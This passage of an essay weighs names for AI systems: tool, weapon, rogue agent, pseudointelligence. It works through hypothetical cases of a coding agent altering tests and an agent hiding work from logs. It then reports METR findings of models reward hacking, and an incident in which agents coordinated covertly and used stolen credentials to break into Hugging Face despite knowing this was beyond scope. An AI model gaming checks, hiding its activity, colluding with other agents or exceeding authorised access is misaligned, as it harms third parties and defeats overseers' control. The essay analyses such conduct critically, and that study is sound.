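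In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, the artist Eryk Salvaggio argues that the agents at Hugging Face were "off leash" rather than rogue. OpenAI had turned off the model's safeguards, given it impossible tasks and left it a way to reach the internet. He says that talk of rogue AI hides these human decisions. He also objects to describing the event as the work of more than a thousand agents, because OpenAI had run one model many times, and such copies can all repeat the same mistake.

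"Off leash" is a better phrase than "rogue" for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't support the view that the agents were mere tools. We put leashes on dogs because dogs have aims of their own. If a dog bites someone after its owner lets it loose, we blame the owner without denying that the dog wanted to bite. So people who think AI agents have goals can agree with Salvaggio about who was responsible.

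The critics also disagree about what the agents did. In an October 2026 column for Random Lengths News, the media scholar Nolan Higdon calls agents that broke loose in a test "unintelligent and unable to follow basic instructions". Higgins thinks the agents in the incidents he discusses weren't breaking instructions at all. Higdon's conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because an agent can break an instruction it understands. Salvaggio quotes a log from the Hugging Face attack in which an agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and then recommended continuing. This suggests that at least one agent had the information it needed to stop.

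Engineers tend to describe the problem more mildly. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, the computer scientist Karthik Vaidhyanathan imagines an AI that has to cut the cost of a company's computers and does it by shutting some of them down. He says the AI may not understand limits that people thought were obvious, and that it isn't rebelling. Ramarao Kanneganti, an executive at an AI company, distinguishes giving an agent information from giving it authority. An AI that can only draft an email can do less damage than one that can also send it. Engineers can follow this advice without deciding whether to call the system a tool or an agent.

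People who call an AI system "rogue" don't always mean to excuse its makers. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio uses "rogue AI" for a kind of danger, and the simplest case he describes is genocidal humans building such a system on purpose. Such a system would be a weapon. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) says that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people is the crime of endangerment, and that prosecuting those who build them should be an option.

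The word "rogue" can still be misleading. Sailors talk about rogue waves without thinking the sea has intentions, but a bank that blames a "rogue trader" may be trying to hide its own poor supervision. The bank may deserve much of the blame even though the trader has a mind and made a real choice. Whether an AI agent has a mind is therefore a poor guide to whether its makers are responsible.

### New names for artificial intelligence

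Other writers want to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law announced that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its director, Emily Tucker, argues in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) that technology companies use these words to sell products and discourage people from asking how they work. She cites research by the FrameWorks Institute, which found that people tended to think of predictive algorithms as a way of seeing the future and didn't seem to recognise that somebody had built them.

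The centre adopted four rules:

- Describe the technology as specifically as possible.
- Say when a company or government is keeping people from understanding it.
- Name the companies that make and spread it.
- Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, "never to the technology itself".

For example, instead of writing that employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions, the centre might write that they use software "advertised as having the ability to label workers' emotions", and add that the makers keep the method secret. This is clearly better because the first version implies that the software works. Tucker also suggests "machine training" instead of "machine learning", since training is something a person does to a machine. She presents the rules as a discipline for the centre's own thinking and doesn't ask others to treat the old terms as taboo.

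In 2019, the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli had proposed a more playful name, "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. According to the newsletter Creative Good, he then asked whether SALAMI would develop consciousness or emotions, and whether a person could fall in love with one. Giacomo (2019), a subscriber to an Italian mailing list, liked the idea but thought that "learning" was still too human a word, and that "algorithms" was wrong because these systems are real software with bugs. He kept the acronym but changed the words to "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences".

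The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take up the joke in their book *The AI Con*, which Creative Good quotes. They suggest "mathy maths" as another substitute, and "stochastic parrots" for large language models, meaning systems that string words together by probability. These names can make an inflated advertisement sound silly, but they are less useful as arguments about minds. If we called people "bags of salty water", it would sound just as silly to ask whether one could fall in love, even though people do.

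The philosopher David Gunkel objects that such names fit only some of the technology. "Applied statistics", for instance, which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested, does not describe the many older AI programs that followed rules people wrote by hand. Gunkel would revive "cybernetics", which the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced in 1948 for the science of communication and control in animals and machines. Its standard example is the thermostat, which controls the temperature of a room without understanding hot and cold. Researchers can use cybernetics to study how a system makes decisions without first deciding whether it thinks. John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence" for a research meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, later said he chose the term partly to escape association with cybernetics.

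Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tells much the same history and concludes that "AI" was a marketing term from the beginning and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text, and the shared name creates the illusion of one machine that can learn to do everything. She says these are separate systems, each built for its purpose. That is true of protein prediction and chess, but less true of translation, programming and conversation, since people now use a single language model for all three. Still, she sensibly recommends that anyone who makes a claim about AI say which technology they mean.

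"Agent" has a similar problem. The Language Log post *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reproduces a paper abstract in which Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni list "agent" among words that carry both a narrow technical meaning and a broader human one at once. An engineer may intend only the technical meaning, while the public takes the word to mean that the program has a will of its own.

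"Tool" has this ambiguity too. AI engineers use the word for the browsers, databases and other programs that an AI agent can operate. In this sense the AI is the user, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics mean.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, does not object to people using more accurate words in their own conversations, but asks them not to interrupt every discussion of AI with a complaint about its name. This request is reasonable when the discussion is about something else, such as whether a product works, but harder to follow when the question is whether a machine is intelligent, because the name already suggests an answer.

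### Floridi's middle position

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls ChatGPT and similar systems agents but denies that they are intelligent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that engineers have built machines that can act successfully without being intelligent. A person usually needs intelligence to write a clear summary or win at chess, so we assume a machine does too. Floridi thinks the machine succeeds in another way, much as a dishwasher cleans plates without doing what a person does at a sink.

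Floridi can call such a machine an agent because his conditions for agency don't require consciousness, understanding or desire. In a 2004 paper, he and J. W. Sanders proposed that an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules by which it responds. They also thought that an artificial agent could be the source of a moral harm without being responsible for it in the way a person is.

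Floridi grants that machines act but denies that they are intelligent. The screwdriver essay on Edge takes almost the reverse view, allowing that machines might one day match our intelligence but denying that they have goals. Both would reject the phrase "intelligent agent", Floridi because of "intelligent" and the essay because of "agent".

Floridi's position has an advantage when a machine does something nobody asked for. He can say that the machine acted, without pretending that a person performed each step. He can also hold its makers responsible, because on his account the machine can't take the blame.

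Floridi's denial that these systems are intelligent is the weaker part of his view. In 2023 he supported it by pointing to made-up information and to failures in elementary logic and simple mathematics. The evidence from mathematics is now weaker. Even Higdon, who calls AI "deeply stupid", mentions a system that recently solved a problem that had baffled researchers, though he suspects that it took the solution from unfinished human work. Floridi could answer that no amount of success would show understanding, but then he could no longer base his claim on machines' mistakes and would need another account of what they lack. Someone with the instrumental view would say that they lack nothing, because "intelligence" means acting successfully across a wide range of tasks.

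### How the names fit the three cases

"Weapon" is the right name for the fraudulent chatbot in Case A, because the gang uses it against pensioners and the name leads people to ask who is using it. The name would still fit if the police arrested the gang and the chatbot went on writing to strangers, just as a landmine is still a weapon after the army that laid it has left. But a weapon can be intelligent. A trained attack dog is more intelligent than a knife, and anyone it might bite has good reason to know this. Calling the chatbot a weapon therefore describes how the gang uses it but doesn't settle whether it is intelligent or pseudo-intelligent.

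The coding agent in Case B, which altered the tests, fits the description of a faulty tool because the programmer wanted working software and didn't get it. Calling it a faulty tool also raises the useful question of where the fault is. Perhaps the developers rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means, or perhaps the programmer should not have let it edit the tests. Kanneganti's distinction between information and authority suggests letting the agent read the tests but not change them, which is an easy precaution.

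But most faulty tools are just bad at their jobs. A hammer with a loose head drives nails badly, but it doesn't make them look as though they are in the wall. The agent in Case B found a way to appear successful, which may have taken some skill. "Faulty" describes how badly the agent serves the programmer and leaves open how capable it is.

Case C, in which an agent leaves some of its work out of the activity logs, is the hardest for this view. If the hidden work is only an extra backup, we can still call the agent a tool, though a badly behaved one. If it serves a goal the operator would reject, neither "tool" nor "weapon" fits well, because the agent doesn't seem to be serving anyone.

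The operator should first check whether the work serves anyone. An intruder might have taken over the agent to use the company's servers, in which case the agent is the intruder's tool. People who think of machines as tools are likely to look for such a person, which is an advantage of their view.

If nobody intended the system's hidden work, people who hold this view can reply that a malfunctioning tool is still a tool. A clock that runs backwards is still a clock, because its makers built it to tell the time. Likewise, software that someone made to manage servers is still a tool, whatever it does afterwards. Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, similarly argues that AI is always directed or trained towards a goal and at present doesn't act autonomously. On this view, the hidden work must come from something people did, such as choosing a bad reward, even if they didn't intend the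 result.

This reply is correct that people built the agent, and they may well be responsible for what it does. But the operator also has to predict what the agent will do next, and calling it a "faulty tool" doesn't help much with that. A plumber can put a bucket under a leaking pipe and expect the water to keep falling in the same place. But if the operator starts checking the logs more carefully, the agent might stop the hidden work, move it to a server that nobody checks, or alter the new records too. To predict which, the operator has to consider what the hidden work achieves and what would allow it to continue, which means treating the agent as something that pursues a goal.

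Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expects this to become common. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he says that AI agents "aren't just tools" and that many of them will act with nobody able to control them or answer for them. He compares living with them to domesticating animals, but admits the comparison has limits, since we may not want to extend our moral feelings about animals to software, and the harm may come from many agents that are each fairly harmless alone. Shutting down a harmful agent, he says, would require tracing the harm to it, finding the hardware it runs on and the person responsible, and having a way to force the hardware off. His forecast may prove wrong, but the term "faulty tool" leaves out these difficulties, because the owner of a faulty drill knows where it is and can unplug it.

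Supporters of the word "tool" could answer that they can predict the agent's behaviour and still call it a tool. Chess players say that a computer "wants" to protect its king, which helps them choose a move even if they think the computer wants nothing. Bruiger allows this kind of shorthand, so he could let the operator ask what the agent is trying to do. Tucker would have more difficulty, because her centre's fourth rule forbids attributing agency to technology. Her centre could write that one company installed the software, another trained it, and neither checked it properly, but it would still need to say what the software did to the logs.

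## The view that the label depends on the test

Some writers think we should stop asking whether a machine is really intelligent and instead describe what it can do. They hold that the question has no answer until somebody names a test. The operator in Case C needs to know whether the agent will keep hiding its work once someone starts checking the logs, and deciding whether to call it intelligent wouldn't help the operator find out.

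This view is more sceptical than the instrumental view, which would call the fraudulent chatbot in Case A intelligent if it did well enough at other tasks too. A sceptic would say that the chatbot persuades a certain share of the pensioners it writes to and hardly any bank employees, and that once we know enough such facts, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is "really" intelligent.

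### Submarines and swimming

The best-known statement of this view is a passing remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *The threats to computing science*, an address he gave in Austin, Texas, in November 1984, he complained that the founders of computing had left the field confused about its own subject. One of his examples was the mathematician Alan Turing, who had looked for a way to settle whether machines can think. Dijkstra called this question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim", but did not explain the comparison.

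In *Ask Not Can Machines Think* (2015), Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, says that whether machines can think and whether submarines can swim are both questions about how we choose to use words. Russian speakers say that submarines swim and English speakers don't, but this makes no difference to what submarines can do. He then discusses what might go wrong with AI systems without deciding whether they think. For example, a program that learns from examples can make new mistakes, which are harder to predict than the repeated mistakes of a program that doesn't learn.

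*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, points out that English speakers say aeroplanes fly. The word "swim" has come to imply moving parts of one's body, but "fly" has not. Russell and Norvig think that English speakers have not yet settled on a meaning for "think", because machines that might think are too new.

Russell and Norvig also point out that a name sometimes depends on what a thing does and sometimes on where it came from. When a chemist first made urea artificially, other chemists agreed that it was urea because it had the right physical properties. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that an artificial wine chemically identical to Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because it wasn't made in the right place in the right way. Russell and Norvig say there is no convention yet for artificial minds. Hanna treats them like the wine,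 because on Hanna's view intelligence requires a living body, while Legg and Hutter treat them like urea, because they don't care how a machine works inside.

The comparison with submarines is less convincing when we don't know what a machine can do. Everybody agrees about how submarines move, so they can only disagree about whether to call it swimming. But someone who says that the coding agent in Case B "doesn't understand" why programmers write tests is partly predicting that it will also go wrong on other tasks that depend on knowing what tests are for, and the developers would want to know whether that is true.

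### "Who cares about definitions of words?"

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* uses a similar argument against people who expect a smart machine to know right from wrong. The commenter asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a paperclip maximiser that mechanically picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips. When someone objects that such a machine "would not be truly intelligent", the commenter answers, "Who cares about definitions of words?", and says that we are in trouble if people ever build it. The objector then agrees that the machine is dangerous because it is super-efficient, though still not intelligent. The commenter privately thinks that being super-efficient in this way is what "superintelligent" means.

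Others in the discussion suggest different names, such as "outcome pump" and "a really powerful optimization process". These might prevent some misunderstandings, because few people would expect an outcome pump to be wise.

But changing the word doesn't show that anyone could build the machine. Another commenter argues that a machine told vaguely to make paperclips might put one in a mirrored box and report that there were infinitely many, or might alter its own program to make the count infinite. A third asks what the problem is if nobody is trying to build a machine that pursues arbitrary, rigid goals efficiently. These objections are about engineering, and calling the machine an "outcome pump" would make them no stronger or weaker.

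Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) agree that the danger doesn't depend on the label, but they think "intelligence" refers to something real. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains explains the difference, even if nobody can define it precisely. Similarly, people used fire long before they understood combustion, and a forest fire can burn people who know no chemistry.

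Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to refer to abilities, whatever internal processes produce them. They imagine an AI that does world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists but reaches its conclusions very differently. They accept that this AI would be "not truly intelligent" by some definitions, but argue that it would still change the world enormously.

The Nobel Prizes are good evidence that humans and chimpanzees differ in some important way, but weaker evidence that a single word will be useful for comparing people with machines. The abilities that let people do chemistry, write novels and plan military campaigns occur together in humans, but a machine might have some without the others.

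### Pseudointelligence in the technical sense

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) borrows an idea from computer science to state how a claim about a machine's ability depends on a test. A program or a physical process produces a pseudorandom sequence of numbers in a regular way, but a particular observer can't tell it from a truly random one. The paper gives the example of two people who toss a coin to decide who goes first in a game. The toss is random enough if the person calling it has only their eyesight, but not if they have sensors that measure how the coin leaves the thumb and a computer fast enough to work out how it will land.

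Murty and colleagues treat ability in the same way. They imagine an evaluator that puts questions to a system, sees only the answers, and then accepts or rejects it as having some ability. They measure how well the evaluator can tell the system from the real thing as follows:

distinction = | P(e accepts g) − P(e accepts μ) |

- e is the evaluator.
- g is the system under test.
- μ is the ability itself, in the form of a source of acceptable answers. (Legg and Hutter use the same letter for an environment.)
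- P is the probability of the event in brackets, and the vertical bars mean that we ignore any minus sign.

If the distinction is no greater than some small number ε (epsilon), chosen in advance, the evaluator can't tell the two apart.

Suppose a system gets 1% of arithmetic questions wrong. An evaluator asks it 20 random questions and accepts it only if every answer is correct. A source of correct answers always passes. The system passes with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the evaluator catches it about 18% of the time and the distinction is 0.18. If we had set ε at 0.2, this evaluator could not tell the system from a perfect calculator. An evaluator that asked 500 questions would catch it about 99% of the time. The system is the same in both cases, so whether it "can do arithmetic perfectly, as far as this evaluator can tell" depends on the evaluator.

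The choice of questions matters as well as their number. If the system makes mistakes only when it divides by seven, an evaluator that suspects this may catch it with one question. The full definition therefore lets the evaluator learn from examples of the ability and choose each question in light of earlier answers. The system learns from examples too, because Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as the capacity to learn various abilities rather than the possession of any one of them. A way of building systems is pseudointelligent, in this technical sense, if the systems it produces will very probably get past the evaluators for every ability on a stated list.

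They conclude that anyone who calls a system intelligent should name the evaluator and the abilities they have in mind, and that developers who spend more on building systems should also spend more on testing them. They also conclude that a system's approval of its own answers is not evidence that it is intelligent, because a system that believes 7 × 8 = 54 will mark 54 as correct.

Calling a machine pseudo-intelligent ordinarily means that it is a sham, but a system that really has an ability is also pseudointelligent in the technical sense, since no evaluator can distinguish it from itself. The technical definition therefore doesn't support using the word as an insult for the fraudulent chatbot.

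The definition is more useful for the coding agent in Case B. The programmer's evaluator was a set of tests, which the agent changed so that it would pass. A second set of tests that the agent could not edit would catch the fault in the program. So the programmer can say exactly what went wrong: the program appeared repaired only to an evaluator that the agent could alter.

The definition doesn't refer to whether a system's goal is good. Murty and colleagues say that technical pseudointelligence doesn't correspond to an ability to respond ethically or responsibly, and that nobody should use it to approve a system without considering the system's likely effects. We could add good conduct to the list of abilities. If the ability were "advising bank customers as an honest bank would", the chatbot in Case A would fail as soon as it asked for a transfer. If it were "persuading strangers to send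 money", the chatbot might do very well. But we choose the list, and critics who disagree about whether good goals are part of intelligence would choose different ones.

### Agents and devices

A similar approach can replace the question of whether a machine is an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's observation that we can explain the same thing by its mechanism or by its goals. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, but physics does. For a thermostat, the two kinds of explanation are about equally simple. For AlphaGo's neural network, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

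Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They call a system a "device" when they describe it by how it responds to each input, and an "agent" when they describe it by what it is trying to achieve. They build a model of each kind, give them equal probability at the start, and watch the system. The probability that it is an agent is then

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent model gave to the moves they observed, and D is the probability that the device model gave to the same moves.

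A small advantage in predicting each move soon makes one label much more probable than the other. Suppose a system makes ten moves, and the agent model gives each a probability of 0.8 while the device model gives each 0.5. After one move, the probability of "agent" is 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62. After five, it is about 0.91. After ten, the agent model's probability for all the moves, A, is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.107, and the device model's, D, is about 0.001, so the probability of "agent" is about 0.99.

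Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device model, each move depended on what was directly in front of the triangle and on its last move. Under the agent model, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was an agent was above 99%. The probability was also above 99% when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was so hard to reach that a device was unlikely to get there at all. When the triangle ran in circles, it was far more probable that it was a device. After a hundred random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92%, though neither model predicted the moves well.

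The result depends on which models the observer compares. If someone improved the device model in the ten-move example so that it also gave each move a probability of 0.8, the probability of "agent" would fall from 0.99 to 0.5, even though the system had made the same moves. In another trial, the triangle followed the walls, and the method classed it as a device. The agent model included no goal of avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to do so. An agent can therefore look like a device if nobody thought to include its goal in the agent model.

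As with technical pseudointelligence, it doesn't matter whether the goal is good. Someone modelling the fraudulent chatbot as an agent would assume that it chooses its words to get as much money as possible. For an honest chatbot, they might assume that the aim is to get pensioners the benefits they are owed. If the two models predict equally well, the two chatbots are equally likely to be agents. People who say that a machine with a worthless goal isn't really an agent must therefore mean something else by "agent".

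The method could also help the operator in Case C tell a simple fault from an agent pursuing a goal. Each new observation of what happens to the hidden work would make one explanation more probable, and the operator could decide what to do without settling what an agent is.

### Whether agency is only in the eye of the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that agency always depends on choices the observer makes. We have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin. They recall the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or leave out. We also have to decide what counts as causing an action, pursuing a goal and adapting to circumstances. A broken thermostat that always sets the heating to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling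 downhill. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's advice to talk about goals where this is useful.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view would make agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They also think behaviour is a poor guide, since the best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck, so they would look inside the system. Some systems only react, some also have a memory but follow fixed rules, and some change their own rules as a result of what they have done. They say that only systems of the last kind could be agents, though changing its own rules doesn't by itself make a system an agent.

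When two systems behave alike, it helps to look inside them, but we still have to choose how to describe them. Kagan and colleagues class ordinary on/off thermostats as systems that only react, and "bang-bang" thermostats as systems with fixed rules and a memory, even though "bang-bang" is the engineers' name for on/off control. The difference may be that one description includes the thermostat's record of whether the heating is already on. If so, what we find inside even a thermostat depends on how we describe it.

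Agency can be real even if it depends on the observer's choices. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track, and both are objective once we say which we mean. But Abel and colleagues don't say how to choose between the possible ways of describing a system. This is an important gap, because an observer who wanted to call every machine a mere device could choose a description that gave this result.

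### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single score can adequately measure intelligence, even one that combines many tests to avoid depending on particular ones, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they think any way of weighting the many possible goals and environments is arbitrary.

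Suppose one system scores 90 at proving theorems and 40 at interpreting photographs, and another scores 60 at both. If the two tasks count equally, the first system has the higher average, 65 to 60. If photographs count three times as much as theorems, the second does, 60 to 52.5. Neither weighting is a mistake. Legg and Hutter would weight the tasks by their complexity, but the measured complexity of a task depends on the choice of programming language.

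Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence may be superhuman at some tasks and worse than a child at others. Even on the same kind of task, it may combine remarkable insight with errors that hardly any person would make. Image recognition programs can be excellent in general and still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics have taken such mistakes to show that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people, and that these mistakes might look equally ridiculous to a creature that never made them, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

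They apply the same caution to success. A language model that does well on an IQ test may lack the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in humans. So neither a strange failure nor a brilliant result on one test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

This affects Mitchell's objection that the climate machine couldn't be superintelligent and still lack common sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unlikely that a machine will outperform people at virtually everything, but they expect machines with great strengths and serious blind spots. Such a machine could be dangerous because of its skill at engineering, even if it was hopeless at understanding requests and so didn't count as superintelligent.

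But the word can become too broad. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) contrast the view that intelligence is one measurable capacity with the "pluralist" view that it is many capacities that can't be ranked against each other. They point out that if every way of coping successfully with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. A pluralist might do better to ask how dangerous, efficient or inventive a system is compared with others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly avoid this problem by saying that intelligence comes in degrees along many dimensions, so an ant can be much less intelligent than a person in most respects even though there is no overall score.

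### The AI effect

People often stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence": "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Chess was once a standard example of human intellect, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute-force calculation.

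Defenders of AI tend to regard dropping a test once a machine passes it as cheating, but sometimes it is reasonable. People thought a machine would need broad understanding to play chess well, and they learned from Deep Blue that chess doesn't require it. It is more suspicious when someone withdraws the word "intelligent" after every success and never says what would change their mind, because then no machine could ever count as intelligent, whatever it could do.

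Naming the test in advance, as a sceptic might suggest, doesn't end the argument either. Turing proposed that a program should pass if, after five minutes of typed conversation, it fooled a questioner into thinking it was a person 30% of the time. Rapaport (2026) reports in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think large language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, others think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

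Philosophers had a similar argument in early 2026, after Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues claimed that language models already have human-level intelligence. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) asked readers what they thought and received about fifty comments. Part of the wider dispute is over whether a test of intelligence should require a body. One argument against requiring a body is that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. A critic in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* finds this argument poor and thinks it unfair to accuse people who want a body in the test of favouring humans. More experiments won't settle this, since both sides know that a chatbot has no body.

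### Why the word still matters

The main objection to the sceptical view is that words have effects even when no prediction depends on them. Calling an artificial wine Château Latour would change its price and might get the seller taken to court, even though the wine would taste the same. Likewise, calling a machine intelligent can affect whether people trust it, buy it or blame it for a mistake, and legislators may write the word into law.

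Dijkstra gives little support to the view that such words don't matter. In the same address as the submarine remark, he complained about a company that advertised "Thought Processors". He thought misleading the public in this way created false expectations, which diverted research towards problems science couldn't solve. In *Computing Science*, he also regretted that people had compared programming notations with natural languages. He thought this had made programming look like a problem of communication and had seriously delayed better ways of understanding it.

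The choice of concept can also influence AI research. Oldenburg and colleagues describe how researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same results. When larger models do better on many tasks, someone who thinks of intelligence as a single capacity sees progress towards a general intelligence that might escape human control. A pluralist sees a collection of separate improvements and worries more about particular uses, such as biased software in criminal courts. People may therefore fail to test for dangers that their concept of intelligence doesn't lead them to look for.

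A sceptic can accept all this. If "is it intelligent?" has no answer until someone names a test, we have to choose how to use the word, and we can choose carefully by considering the effects of each option. A bank protecting its customers from the chatbot in Case A might worry that "intelligent" sounded like praise and that "pseudo-intelligent" made the chatbot sound easy to spot. It could leave out both words and warn customers that the messages will answer every doubt convincingly, so they should stop replying and ring the number on their bank card.

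## Whether capable AI systems know what was wanted, and whether their goals improve with ability

Critics who expect an intelligent machine to avoid false goals are partly making predictions. If Mitchell and Loosemore are right that pursuing a misread goal shows a lack of understanding, systems that understand more should do what people mean more often. If intelligence also brings better goals, more capable systems should be more likely to give up goals that aren't worth pursuing. The galaxy-controlling machines in the stories don't exist, but researchers can look for both trends in current systems.

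A system may know a norm, state it or act on it without doing all three. A driver may know the speed limit, recite it to a police officer and still drive too fast. Another driver who doesn't know the limit may keep to it by following the car in front. Researchers can see what an AI system writes and does, but they have to infer what it knows. If it writes that the user wouldn't want something, it may only be repeating a common phrase. We have better evidence that it knows if it also uses the information, for instance to predict how the user will check its work.

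### Cheating on tests

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found in 2025 that some systems were reward hacking in its tests. It caught them partly by monitoring their chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers or acts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the systems were aware that this behaviour was "not in line with user intentions" and cheated anyway. According to METR's original account of the work, from June 2025, when it asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, whether its cheating was what the user had intended, o3 answered that it was not.

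This is close to the test suggested earlier for the coding agent in Case B, which altered the tests instead of fixing the program. The result counts against the view that such a system must have misread its instructions. But asking afterwards may lead the system to answer no, since people seldom ask "Did you do what I wanted?" when they are satisfied. A fair test would put the same question to systems that had solved the task honestly, to check that they don't answer no too.

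Chains of thought are better evidence in this respect, because the system writes them before anyone asks. They can leave things out, so METR also tested how much they reveal. It gave systems clues to questions they could hardly have answered without them. When a system had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always tell from the chain of thought that it was using one. So a chain of thought is a fairly good guide to complicated reasoning, though a system might still take a simple shortcut without mentioning it.

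An agent that passes a test without doing what people want isn't always cheating. METR also ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. The agent may have tried to write good code without knowing what the reviewers expected, in which case Mitchell's explanation could be right, but we can't tell from the failed reviews alone.

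### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides much more evidence, because investigators could read what the agents wrote during it. OpenAI said it was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, to decide what safeguards they needed. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. It was told to use one particular weakness in the program and warned that it would fail if it used any other. Each agent was supposed to work alone. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, so many agents had accidentally been given an impossible task.

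Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, at first mostly to ask for help and later to share ways of cheating. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they used stolen credentials and accessed private data.

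METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked, rather than in stealing answers. It had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. When the AI system had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked understanding the scorer for around 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%.

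The agents didn't need to know any of this. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't hand it in because they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have got full marks. Their misunderstanding of how the testers would check the work therefore contributed to the break-in. But they understood well enough what the testers wanted, since they worked hard to make it look as though they had done it.

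The agents also wrote that they were going beyond the task. METR searched between 10 and 30 of their records for such statements and found that agents often described their own or other agents' conduct as unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Before METR's report came out, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating, which is now hard to believe, at least of the agents that wrote such statements.

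We suggested earlier that the developers in Case B might remind the agent of the programmer's purpose and see whether it stopped. The agents at OpenAI had such a reminder in their instructions from the start, but they discussed the restriction at length and treated it as an obstacle. We would expect this of a system that knows what people want but has some other goal.

Someone who agrees with Mitchell might reply that the agents still lacked common sense, because a sensible person given an impossible task would tell whoever had set it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none of them did. Some wrote that reporting it wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it, but they didn't look for one. This is a fair criticism of their judgement, but it is different from saying that they misunderstood the instructions. It is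 closer to the complaint that an intelligent agent would ask whether its goal was still worth pursuing.

A few agents did act on norms. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another went on using stolen credentials but held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for permission. One refused, saying this would manipulate a real person, and the third agent gave up the idea. So norms could influence what the agents did, but METR found that ethical doubts only rarely limited their behaviour.

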